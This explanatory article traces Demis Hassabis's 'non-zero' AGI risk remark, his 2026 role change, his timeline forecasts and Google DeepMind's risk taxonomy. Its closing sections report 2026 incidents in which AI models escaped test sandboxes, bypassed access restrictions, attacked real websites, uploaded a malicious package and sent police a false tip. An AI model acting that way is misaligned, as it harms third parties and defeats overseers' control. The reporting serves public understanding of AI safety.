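# Demis Hassabis on the "non-zero" risk of disaster from AGI, and the DeepMind Institute

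## Hassabis, AGI and the launch of the institute: the background

Demis Hassabis is a London-born scientist who co-founded the artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory DeepMind in 2010 and ran it until August 2026, for most of that time as part of Google. He has said several times that the probability of a disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system with the full range of human mental abilities, is "non-zero". The phrase resurfaced in September 2026, when Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays and research on AGI, with Hassabis as one of its three directors. A French news report, *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind, un groupe de réflexion*, put the words "Probabilité non nulle de désastre" beside his name in its headline. There is no evidence that he used the phrase at the launch.

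### Career

Hassabis was a chess prodigy, then a video game developer, then a neuroscientist, according to McDowell's (2026) profile for Stanford's business school. He founded DeepMind with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, according to Gizmodo's *Google DeepMind Boss Demis Hassabis Steps Down From CEO Role*. He says he confused early investors by telling them that the company would first solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for around $650 million, according to Cai's Reuters report *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role*, and Hassabis went on running it from London. His program AlphaGo beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016. Four years later, AlphaFold 2 solved the fifty-year-old biology problem of predicting a protein's structure, as the Google executive James Manyika recalled when he introduced Hassabis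 in a publication of the American Academy of Arts & Sciences. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for their work on AlphaFold. In 2023, after OpenAI's ChatGPT had caught Google off guard, the company merged DeepMind with its other AI research group, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind, and made Hassabis chief executive. He also heads Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that DeepMind spun out in 2021.

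### From chief executive to chair

Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced on 5 August 2026 that Hassabis was giving up the title of chief executive of Google DeepMind. He became the laboratory's chair and took a new post as Alphabet's chief scientist. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the chief technology officer, took over running the laboratory day to day as a senior vice president. Kavukcuoglu reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, so the laboratory no longer has its own chief executive.

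*The next chapter of our AI momentum* contains memos to staff in which Pichai and Hassabis gave their reasons. Hassabis wrote that AGI now felt "close at hand" and that he wanted "the time and space to focus on the big picture". Pichai wrote that Hassabis had already been spending much of his time on outside engagements, and that the two had long discussed a role focused entirely on the future of AGI. An Alphabet spokesperson told Reuters that Hassabis would work on research and strategy related to AGI's effects on society and would have few direct reports.

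The memos hardly mention the laboratory's troubles that summer. Google had planned to release Gemini 3.5 Pro, the flagship version of its main AI model, in June, but still had not done so in August. Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of the Gemini project, had gone to OpenAI and Jumper was going to Anthropic, the two rivals that Google was trying to catch. On the same day as Hassabis's move, Google announced that Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, was leaving to start a company with three other senior researchers. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) described a groundswell of pushback from employees, and some of its sources inside the company blamed the late model partly on low morale. A day later, Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) called the change the biggest upheaval among AI executives since OpenAI briefly removed Sam Altman in 2023. Nolan's *How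 stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026) also discussed the move in the context of these troubles.

Money was also a factor. Some people who had worked with Hassabis told Reuters in 2025 that he often put science ahead of earning revenue for Google, which his allies in the company denied. A single unnamed source in Cai's report said that senior leaders at Google Cloud, the company's main source of AI revenue, were pleased when Kavukcuoglu took over.

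Alphabet gave no details of what had brought the change about, and none of this proves that anyone pushed Hassabis out. The official and unofficial explanations can both be true. The official one fits what Hassabis did before and after: he published a long essay on AI policy three weeks before the change and helped to launch an institute six weeks after it. The unofficial one better explains the timing and the tone of Kavukcuoglu's memo, in which he promised "absolute intention and velocity". Since August 2026, Kavukcuoglu has been in charge of the people who build Gemini, and Hassabis has advised them. When Hassabis says how fast companies should release models, he is therefore no longer speaking as the person who runs Google's model development.

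Hassabis's title is easy to get wrong because it changed between mid-July and the launch of the institute on 16 September. He was still chief executive in mid-July, when Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *‘Future is not yet written’* (2026) gave him that title, and he signed his July essay with it. By the launch he was chair, as Curi (2026) correctly reported in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*. Some outlets kept using the old title, including a Chinese report of 22 October.

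### What he means by AGI

AGI has no single accepted definition. In his July 2026 essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis defines it as "a system that exhibits all the cognitive capabilities the brain has". The institute's launch essay, which he wrote with Legg and Manyika, uses practically the same definition, according to Constantin's *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (2026).

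The word "all" makes Hassabis's definition strict, since one lasting gap is enough to rule a system out. Google (2025), introducing a Google DeepMind safety paper, had defined AGI more loosely as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". A system that outperforms people at law, programming and medical diagnosis but cannot come up with an original scientific idea might well count as AGI on Google's definition, but not on Hassabis's. In an October 2026 interview, reported in InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»* (2026), Hassabis stressed the word "general" and said that AGI would have to differ from present models in thinking consistently and having original ideas.

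By this standard AGI did not exist when the institute opened. The launch essay concedes that current systems still fail at some basic tasks but says those gaps should close soon, and Legg told the *Financial Times* that it was premature to declare AGI achieved. Because a strict definition puts the arrival of AGI later than a loose one would, AI systems could develop many dangerous capabilities before any of them meets it. Hassabis's July essay treats the threat that AI models pose to cybersecurity as already visible.

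### What p(doom) means

People who follow AI often express their worry as a number, informally called p(doom), where "p" stands for probability and "doom" for a catastrophe that AI causes. They differ on what counts as doom. Some mean only human extinction. Others include a permanent loss of human control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can correct or stop them, though people may survive. Still others include lesser catastrophes, such as an attack that kills a great many people but from which society recovers.

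The choice of definition can change the figure a great deal. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of extinction at 2%, the chance of a permanent loss of control that humanity survives at a further 5%, and the chance of a lesser catastrophe at a further 20%. The same opinion then gives a p(doom) of 2%, 7% or 27%, depending on what "doom" means. The figure also depends on the period (the next ten years, or all of the future) and on whether the speaker assumes that somebody will build AGI. Comparing two people's numbers may therefore not show whether they agree. Hassabis's "non-zero" is the same sort of estimate, but he gives no number and says "disaster" where others say "doom".

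### When he expects it

Hassabis's forecasts changed a lot in less than a year. On 4 December 2025, he told a conference in San Francisco that AGI was "5 to 10 years away", according to Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks*. He guessed at the time that larger versions of existing systems would not be enough, and that one or two more breakthroughs on the scale of AlphaGo or the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, would be needed.

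In April 2026 Hassabis thought AGI would very likely come within five years, with computing power as the largest bottleneck, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). In May, around Google's annual developer conference, he said he broadly expected AGI around 2030 but now saw 2029 as possible. He explained in Axios' *DeepMind CEO* that he had grown more confident that the industry was on the right technical path. At Stanford in June he estimated three to five years, with a margin of error of at most a year. The July essay describes AGI as "probably only a few short years away", and the August memo describes it as "close at hand". By October his estimate was two to three years, in an interview with *The Wall Street Journal* summarised in Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* and elsewhere.

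These statements can't all be compared directly, because some are ranges, the April one is a probability with a deadline, and the July one has no date. But the first and last can be. In December 2025, Hassabis expected AGI in five to ten years, or between the end of 2030 and the end of 2035. In October 2026, he expected it in two to three years, or between late 2028 and late 2029. The earliest date is now about two years earlier, and the latest about six. He also sounds much surer of the date, since his range has narrowed from five years to one.

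That is a narrow window for a technology that he thought, ten months earlier, still lacked one or two major discoveries. He must now expect those discoveries very soon, believe they have been made, or no longer think them necessary. 澎湃新闻 attributes the new estimate partly to progress at Isomorphic Labs, which had raised $2.1 billion in May and planned its first human trial. This is weak support, because a system that succeeds at designing drugs is still far from having all the cognitive capabilities of the brain.

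Another reason for some caution about Hassabis's forecasts is that he wants them to influence the people who hear them. At the May conference he said that humanity was standing in the "foothills of the singularity", the singularity being a supposed point at which technological change becomes too fast for people to foresee. He then told Axios that some of his terms were "a little bit provocative", and that he had chosen them to make governments, economists and the public prepare with more urgency. His forecasts may still be entirely sincere, and their steady movement in one direction suggests that they are.

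### The institute and the order of events

The DeepMind Institute (DMI) opened on 16 September 2026 with Hassabis, Manyika and Legg as directors and Legg also serving as managing editor. It publishes essays on AGI by researchers inside and outside Google. Its website carries a disclaimer that the essays reflect their authors' ideas, not Google's official view.

The institute launched during a public argument about how fast AI should be developed. Four days earlier, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had said that the industry must slow down. The institute's later publications included *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026), which proposed on 24 September that AGI may arrive as a society of many AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) rather than as one general-purpose mind. By then such agents had also caused trouble, including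 break-ins to computer networks. At a summit in Dublin on 14 October, Hassabis called these incidents "early warning shots", according to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026). He thought that larger ones could follow within a year or two if security did not improve.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 4 December 2025 | Hassabis says AGI is "5 to 10 years away" | Axios |
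| April 2026 | He thinks AGI very likely within five years | 澎湃新闻 |
| May 2026 | He expects AGI around 2030, possibly in 2029 | Axios |
| June 2026 | He gives three to five years, in a conversation at Stanford | 澎湃新闻 |
| 14 July 2026 | He publishes an essay proposing a US-led standards body to test the most capable AI models | Axios |
| 5 August 2026 | Alphabet announces his move from chief executive to chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet | Cai |
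| 12 September 2026 | Amodei says the AI industry must slow down | Constantin |
| 16 September 2026 | Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute | Curi |
| 24 September 2026 | The institute publishes an essay on AGI as a society of agents | Bratton and colleagues |
| 14 October 2026 | Hassabis warns in Dublin about hacking by AI agents | The News International |
| 22 October 2026 | 澎湃新闻 reports his new forecast of two to three years | 澎湃新闻 |

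## What Hassabis said, and where the phrase comes from

The French technology site Developpez.com covered the launch of the DeepMind Institute under a headline that ended « Probabilité non nulle de désastre », d'après Demis Hassabis ("non-zero probability of disaster", according to Demis Hassabis). The wording is roughly his, because he called the risk "non-zero" in two interviews in 2025. No evidence supports the headline's implication that he was talking about the launch.

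### The headlines of September and April 2026

The summary accompanying *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind, un groupe de réflexion* begins with other topics, including the directors' admission that the technology "manque encore de cohérence et de créativité" (still lacks consistency and creativity).

The phrase was also in use before the institute opened. By mid-April 2026, five months earlier, the news aggregator Ground News had listed an article with the same phrase in its headline.

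It is unclear which remark the April headline is based on. Hassabis was talking publicly about AGI that month, so the writer may have used a new comment, or may equally have gone back to the interviews of 2025. Either way, the wording was already available by September, and Developpez.com did not need a new statement from him to use it.

The French headline capitalises "Probabilité" in the middle of a sentence, which also suggests that the writer copied the opening words of another title. This evidence is weak, since French writers sometimes capitalise the first word of a quotation anyway.

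### The Axios interview of December 2025

In the more recent of the two interviews, Axios co-founder Mike Allen questioned Hassabis on stage at an Axios conference in San Francisco on 4 December 2025. Google DeepMind was doing well at the time, and recent advances in its Gemini model had prompted a "code red" at OpenAI. Hassabis made his remarks about risk well before the model delays and departures of the following summer.

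*How Demis Hassabis Sees the Path to AGI*, an online summary of the conversation, contains the fullest account of his answer on p(doom). He called the probability "non-zero" and dismissed precise percentages as "nonsense because no one knows". But he said that if the probability is non-zero, "you must put significant resources and attention on that".

So Hassabis accepts that the probability is above zero and objects only to putting a figure on it. These positions are consistent, because a person can see ways AGI might go badly wrong without having the data to estimate how likely they are. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of past fires, but no such records exist for AGI. Whether a listener learns anything useful from Hassabis's position depends partly on what else he has said about the size of the risk.

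Hassabis reached a practical conclusion about resources without putting a number on the risk. The list of insights at the end of *How Demis Hassabis Sees the Path to AGI* overstates this conclusion by describing him as committing significant resources to safety. The words it quotes describe what anyone who accepts a non-zero risk ought to do. Hassabis ran a large laboratory at the time and presumably included himself, but he named no budget, and the quoted words contain no promise.

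It is not entirely clear what Hassabis was calling non-zero. The summary treats the answer as his p(doom), but the word came up in connection with the possibility that advanced systems could "jump the guardrail", meaning escape the limits their developers had set. That worry is close to loss of control, and it is narrower and less final than doom, because a system might escape its limits and do little harm, or do harm that people could repair. A headline that describes this as a "probability of disaster" may therefore make his remark broader and more severe.

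Hassabis offered a reason for optimism in the same conversation. He expects the market to reward responsible companies, because businesses that buy AI want guarantees about how it will behave, and a developer whose model misbehaves will lose customers. The summary's writer noted that he did not fully address whether this would hold for systems at the level of AGI. This is a serious gap because customers can punish a developer for a failure only after it happens, which works for a faulty product but does not protect against a catastrophe that cannot be undone. Competition may also discourage caution. Hassabis put the American lead over Chinese laboratories at "months, not years", and a company that spent those months on extra testing could lose that lead.

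Axios' own article about the interview does not include the phrase "non-zero" or mention p(doom). It led with Hassabis' forecast for AGI. On risk, it reported his concern about cyberattacks on energy and water systems, and it ended with his hope for "radical abundance", a future in which AI has helped to solve humanity's biggest problems. The omission may help to explain why the remark later circulated in so many forms, since other writers had no standard printed version to copy and had to work from the recording or from one another.

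### The Fridman interview of July 2025

Hassabis had given much the same answer five months earlier, in July 2025, on Lex Fridman's podcast. Fridman asked for his p(doom), and Hassabis replied that he did not have a number, because a number would imply a precision that did not exist. He then said the risk was "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible".

He stressed how uncertain everything was, including how quickly the technology would advance and how easy it would be to control. He said AI might cure diseases and end scarcity, or might lead to catastrophe. He concluded that the sensible course was to proceed with cautious optimism.

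In both interviews, Hassabis refuses to give a percentage and says that the risk is above zero. His practical advice emphasizes cautious optimism in July and significant resources in December, but a person can easily hold both views.

The important difference is "probably non-negligible". A risk can be above zero and still be too small to bother with, and in July Hassabis indicated that he thought this one was probably not that small. He was definite only that the risk was above zero, and only that claim appeared in the headlines of 2026. A reader who knows only the French headline has therefore missed the best indication of how worried he is.

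### The extinction statement of May 2023

Hassabis had signed a public warning two years before either interview. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The other signatories included Hassabis's co-founder Shane Legg, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

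The statement names extinction, a much more specific outcome than "doom" or "disaster", but gives no probability, not even "non-zero". The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war implies that the signatories thought the danger serious enough to merit governments' attention alongside those risks. Like the December argument, the statement calls for action without first settling how likely extinction is.

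Hassabis very probably sees a non-zero chance of human extinction from AI, since it would be odd to ask the world to prioritize reducing a risk he considered to be zero. But this is an inference from two separate statements. He signed the sentence about extinction along with hundreds of other people, so it is evidence of what he agrees with, not of how he talks. When he said "non-zero" in his own words, he was answering questions about p(doom) or about systems escaping control, neither of which has to mean extinction.

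### From a remark to a headline

Hassabis himself said "non-zero", and the rest of the phrase probably came from people writing about him. A French headline writer reporting that his p(doom) was non-zero would have to spell out "p(doom)". "Probabilité non nulle" is the ordinary French for "non-zero probability", and "désastre" is a reasonable choice for "doom", so the French phrase is very close to a literal translation of his answer.

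A headline writer is therefore more likely than Hassabis to have chosen the word "disaster", which now usually accompanies "non-zero" when people cite him. It is milder than "doom", which suggests that there is no recovery, whereas societies recover from even terrible disasters. "Disaster" is a fair paraphrase in a short account of his view, but the quotation marks around it imply that he used the word.

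The same thing happened in English within weeks of the Axios interview. A blog post, *Demis Hassabis warns about AI* (2025), quotes him in its headline as saying "The risk of a catastrophic scenario is not zero." The post names the San Francisco conference as the occasion, so its writer almost certainly had the same remark in mind, but the short, conversational "non-zero" is now a complete and rather formal sentence. The wording may have changed because his answer was translated into another language and then back into English.

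The table separates his words from other people's versions of them.

| Date | Wording | Where it appeared | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | "definitely non-zero", "probably non-negligible" | Fridman's podcast | His own words |
| 4 December 2025 | "non-zero", with percentages as "nonsense because no one knows" | Interview with Allen | His words, as quoted in a summary |
| December 2025 | "The risk of a catastrophic scenario is not zero" | Headline of a blog post | Paraphrase inside quotation marks |
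| By mid-April 2026 | The same phrase as in the September headline | Headline listed by Ground News | Underlying remark unclear |
| September 2026 | « Probabilité non nulle de désastre » | Headline on Developpez.com | Probably a translated paraphrase, inside quotation marks |

None of these versions badly misrepresents Hassabis. All of them keep the claim that the risk is above zero, and none adds a figure he did not give. However, the September headline is misleading about timing. It attaches an older remark to the launch of a research and essay platform, which makes the launch look like the occasion for a warning.

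### The launch and the October warnings

No known source places the phrase in the institute's launch essay, Hassabis's posts that day, or his remarks of October 2026. English-language coverage of the launch emphasised other matters. Curi introduced the institute as an attempt to make complex academic research accessible to the public. Constantin highlighted its interest in safety and in giving everyone a stake in the growth that AI brings. On its home page, the institute presents the launch essay as a call for "interdisciplinary thinking" about the "profound implications" of AGI. Hassabis may have used the phrase that day without anyone reporting it, but the headline can be explained without assuming that he did.

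The term "non-zero" was, however, in the news just before the institute's launch. On 8 September 2026, researchers at Anthropic acknowledged what Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) described as a "non-zero chance" of AI killing humanity within a decade. One of them, Jacob Coxon, wrote that "No other human activity poses this level of danger." Their claim differed from Hassabis's 2025 remarks, which specified neither an outcome nor a period. But the institute opened eight days later, and an editor describing Hassabis's concerns may have found the term topical.

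Hassabis's warning about AI agents at the Dublin summit in October was more specific than "non-zero". ABC Color's *Agentes de IA podrían causar “incidentes graves" en uno o dos años* (2026), which carried a report by the news agency AFP, quoted him in Spanish as warning of "serious incidents". He named the cause, gave a period of one or two years, and said what companies and governments could do about it, which was to improve security. His warning was also less extreme, because a serious incident may fall far short of doom.

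Other reports of the summit again mixed his words with journalists' own. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief warns AI hacks are just the beginning* (2026) replaced his "early warning shots" with "the opening salvos of an automated era", which it printed without quotation marks. The change matters a little because a warning shot is meant to prevent a fight, while an opening salvo begins one. The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026) gave more weight to his view that governments must balance regulation against the opportunities of AI.

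## Which disasters he has in mind

When interviewers ask Hassabis what could go wrong with AGI, he usually names misuse, in which people use a capable AI system for harmful ends, and loss of control. He called these the "two main buckets of risk" when speaking to TIME magazine in April 2025 (Perrigo, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, 2025).

Perrigo asked for the worst-case scenario, and Hassabis replied with two problems that the field has to solve. When Perrigo objected that this was not a worst case, Hassabis gave an example of misuse. His answers were much clearer about causes than outcomes, and he did not describe what would happen to a society that had lost control of its AI systems, which many people think of first when they hear "p(doom)".

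### Misuse

Hassabis worries about misuse because the same ability can often help or harm. He told Perrigo that a system that can find cures could also find toxins. A drug-design program has to estimate which molecules would poison a patient so that chemists can discard them, and someone who kept those molecules instead would have a list of candidate poisons. That person would still need materials and skill to make the poison and spread it, but an AI system that gave good advice on those steps would make both easier.

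In the December 2025 interview with Axios, Hassabis gave the example of cyberattacks on energy and water systems. An attacker who wants to cut off a city's power has to find a flaw in a utility's software, write code that exploits it, and reach the machines that run the equipment before anyone notices. A capable AI system could help with every step and then repeat the attack on many utilities at once. Engineers know how to recover from one power cut, but many at the same time could be far worse, because water pumps, hospitals and phone networks need electricity, and so do the crews trying to restore it. This would be a disaster, though it probably wouldn't cause human extinction.

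Hassabis said that those who might misuse AI range from individuals to "rogue nations". He called keeping dangerous abilities away from them "a really hard conundrum", since scientists need access to the same systems. Open-source models make this harder because, as Hassabis acknowledged, anyone in the world can use them for anything. Defenders can use AI too, and he said that DeepMind had a moral duty to help with cyber defence and biosecurity.

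People may also disagree about who counts as a bad actor. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Hassabis obtained a pledge that the company would never use its AI for military purposes. Google has since dropped the pledge, and it sells services that include DeepMind's AI to the armed forces of the United States and Israel, among others. A critic of those armed forces might see this as misuse, while Hassabis sees it as legitimate defence. He denied that he had compromised, arguing that the world had become more dangerous, that nobody could take the survival of democratic values for granted, and that the benefits of any project still had to substantially outweigh the harms.

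### Loss of control

Hassabis called the other danger "risk from the technology itself" as it becomes more autonomous. He asked how people could understand such systems, stay in charge of them, and set guardrails that a highly capable, self-improving system could not move.

*Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, gives a small hypothetical example of how the problem can begin. A user asks an AI system to book cinema tickets, and it hacks into the ticketing computer and takes seats that other people have already booked. It has done what the user asked in a way the user would never have wanted, though nobody acted out of malice.

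A shortcut like that could become a catastrophe only if the system had access to something more important than cinema seats and people failed to stop it. They might not notice in time, or the system might have copied itself to other computers, so that switching off the original no longer helped. Self-improvement would make the system harder to stop, because the developers would have tested their safeguards on a weaker version.

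In May 2026 Hassabis told Axios that the leading laboratories were all "quite focused" on AI that speeds up its own development, and that such systems carried risks. He said he had so far seen only "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make human engineers more productive. He described the coming year of AI agents as "a little bit like a practice run" for AGI. People already have to supervise agents that act on their own, while the agents' mistakes are still small enough to recover from. But this practice helps only if people change what they do afterwards, and it may not prepare them for a system that can outwit its supervisors.

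Perrigo asked whether AI systems that seek power and deceive people were the likely result of current development or an unlikely extreme. Hassabis declined to give a number, as he would again in July and December, and noted that experts disagreed. He saw some evidence that control might be easier than the most pessimistic researchers had expected, but still thought the risk "significant".

He also presented misuse and loss of control as separate challenges, and said that meeting both would lead to an "amazing future". But efforts to prevent loss of control could make misuse worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current methods of making AI follow human goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably does what its user wants is also more useful to a terrorist. They think that methods without this drawback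 are possible in principle, and they recommend combining them with good governance and with controls that work even if a system's goals are wrong.

### Google DeepMind's four risk areas

In the same month as the TIME interview, Google DeepMind published a much more detailed account of the dangers, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025). Hassabis is not an author, but his co-founder Shane Legg is. The paper covers "severe harm", meaning incidents serious enough to significantly harm humanity, and sorts risks by cause because different causes call for different defences.

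| Risk area | What goes wrong | Example | Hassabis's counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately has the system cause harm, against the developer's intent | A hacker gets help with attacks on critical infrastructure | Misuse |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend | A system gives convincing answers that it knows are wrong | Loss of control |
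| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing that it will | An agent running a power grid overloads a line that needs maintenance | None |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or AI systems interact harmfully, and no single one is at fault | People gradually lose their influence over events | None |

Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" very broadly. They apply it even when training has given a system a harmful bias that works like an instinct, so the word does not imply that the system is conscious or spiteful.

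Hassabis's two dangers match the areas on which the paper concentrates. Shah and colleagues set mistakes aside because ordinary engineering practices, such as testing, should make severe accidents unlikely. They set structural risks aside because a single developer can do little about them without new norms or institutions. The areas overlap. For example, a hacker could cause a power cut with an AI system's help, a misaligned agent could cause one while pursuing some other goal, and a badly informed agent could cause one by accidentally burning out a line. Each case would require different preventive measures.

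Loss of control also doesn't match misalignment exactly, because Shah and colleagues divide it among three of their areas. They treat it as misuse if someone deliberately releases an AI system to act without restraint, as misalignment if a system escapes against everyone's wishes, and as a structural risk if people slowly hand over so many decisions that they no longer direct events. Hassabis's talk of guardrails fits the escaping system best. It hardly covers the slow handover, since nothing breaks through a guardrail in that case.

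Hassabis also worries about structural problems, though they aren't among the two dangers he lists. When Perrigo asked what kept him awake at night, he named the lack of international standards and of cooperation between countries, companies and researchers. Without them, pressure to skip extra testing could make both dangers worse.

Shah and colleagues propose to counter misuse by testing whether a model has dangerous abilities and, if so, restricting who can use them, monitoring use, and protecting the model from theft. For misalignment, they propose that developers first try to train a system with the right goals, using other AI systems to help judge its work. In case the training fails, developers would also limit the system's access and monitor its behaviour as if it were an untrustworthy employee. The plan deliberately leaves out superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability,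 because nobody yet knows what abilities it would have.

### What critics made of the paper

The paper names human extinction as a clear case of severe harm but, as Nolan noted in *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030* (2025), does not say specifically how AGI might cause it. Hassabis's TIME interview leaves a similar gap. A safety plan can do without a full account of how extinction would happen, since blocking a hacker's access helps whatever the hacker intends. But neither source gives readers much help in judging how likely the worst outcome is.

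Anthony Aguirre, director of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan the paper was an admirable effort but "much more is needed". He thought developers were far closer to building superhuman AI than to understanding how to control it, if control was possible at all. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, instead objected that AGI was too loosely defined for scientists to evaluate rigorously. A Google spokesperson replied that the proposed safeguards would work under more than one definition.

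According to Best of AI's summary of an article by the news site TechCrunch, other specialists were sceptical too. Matthew Guzdial, a computer scientist, doubted that AI would recursively improve itself. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology and law, worried more about models learning from the inaccurate output of other models.

Guzdial's doubt is somewhat less convincing than it was in 2025, given the productivity gains Hassabis described a year later, although faster engineers are still far from a system that improves itself unaided. Khlaaf's point is still a good reason to distrust forecasts of when AGI will arrive, but it matters less for safety, because AI systems began causing trouble in 2026 whether or not they counted as AGI.

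### The Dublin speech

At the AI summit in Dublin on 14 October 2026, Hassabis called the recent hacking by AI agents "early warning shots" because "systems aren't that powerful yet, so the incidents aren't that major", The News International reported. He therefore forecast larger incidents within a year or two.

The argument is that an agent that exceeds its limits today does little damage because it can't do much, but a more capable successor that exceeds its limits just as often will do more damage. According to 刘 (2026), in *谷歌首席科学家警告：AI智能体攻击事件是“早期预警信号*, Hassabis also said that the autonomy that makes agents more useful makes them riskier. Customers are paying for that autonomy, so developers can't simply remove it to remove the risk.

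Hassabis had already used the phrase "warning shot" in May about Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model whose abilities had caught businesses and governments unprepared, Axios reported. That warning was about how quickly AI was advancing, while the one in Dublin was about agents doing things nobody had authorised.

Hassabis recommended borrowing safety practices from biology and the nuclear industry. Nuclear operators need a licence before they start a reactor, put several independent barriers between the fuel and the public, and report minor faults so that others can learn from them. AI developers could copy all of this to some extent, and their published accounts of the 2026 incidents already resemble fault reports. But the comparison is limited, because a reactor stays in one place and needs materials that inspectors can track, while anyone who obtains a model's files can copy them in an afternoon.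 Engineers also understand how a reactor fails much better than anyone understands why a model misbehaves.

He seemed aware that fixed rules would fit badly, as he called for a certification process that was "proportionate with the risks" and could change quickly with the technology. He also supported an international standards body. InternetUA's *Глава Google DeepMind попередив про загрозу масштабних кібератак за допомогою ШІ* (2026), which relayed a Reuters report, noted that he had not signed a letter in which more than 400 scientists called for similar restrictions.

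Other speakers shared his concern. Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission said that hacking and "so-called rogue AI" undermined trust in the technology, according to a caption in The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026). Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, wanted AI systems to have "safety brakes" that let people slow them down or shut them off, especially where they run critical infrastructure, The News International reported. Such brakes would help only if someone knew when to use them, and nobody did in several of the year's incidents.

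### The incidents of 2026

Five days before the speech, Anthropic had published a collection of misbehaviour by its Claude models during tests and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the cases into four groups:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
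- It worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits on the tool with which it fetched web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies, and Anthropic briefed the White House. It judged the real-world impact minimal.

In the case that drew the most attention, Claude Haiku 4.5, an older, smaller model, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. On 18 July, it was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, as Anthropic had instructed. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, but the page contained no description. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, buy anything, enter personal data or submit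 anything destructive, but its instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

The police website marked the tip as spam, and no detective followed it up. The police still criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). They reminded the company that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families" (Associated Press, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, Fortune, 2026). Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

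The hacking Hassabis mentioned was more serious. In July OpenAI disclosed that agents in one of its internal security tests had broken through the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then got into some systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and accessed a limited amount of private data, 刘 reported.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its own models. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the targets they attacked were real. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python code, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs, according to The Next Web's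 *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

A fourth break-in, from January, came to light only in August because Anthropic's first search of its records had missed it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts, which found nothing else as serious.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience with Mythos 5. It asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left the internet connection on, as it usually did then. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer allows internet access by default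 in its cyber tests.

All of these incidents involved models from Anthropic or OpenAI, so in Dublin Hassabis was drawing lessons from his competitors' failures. This does not show that Google's models are safer, because Anthropic found many of its cases by searching its own records and then published them, and a company that searched less would have fewer cases to publish.

### From incidents to disaster

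A confused model that attacks a real website is very different from an AI system that nobody can stop, because people could correct the behaviour once they knew about it. The behaviour also does not resemble that of a system with its own plans for power. Anthropic stressed that its models never departed from the exercises it had set them, and that some tried to stop. Each break-in involved a single copy of Claude, which did not try to coordinate with other agents or hide the evidence.

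When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Mythos 5 still attacked, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. This is stronger evidence of a problem with the model than the original break-in, because its mistaken belief that it was in a simulation explains less of what it did.

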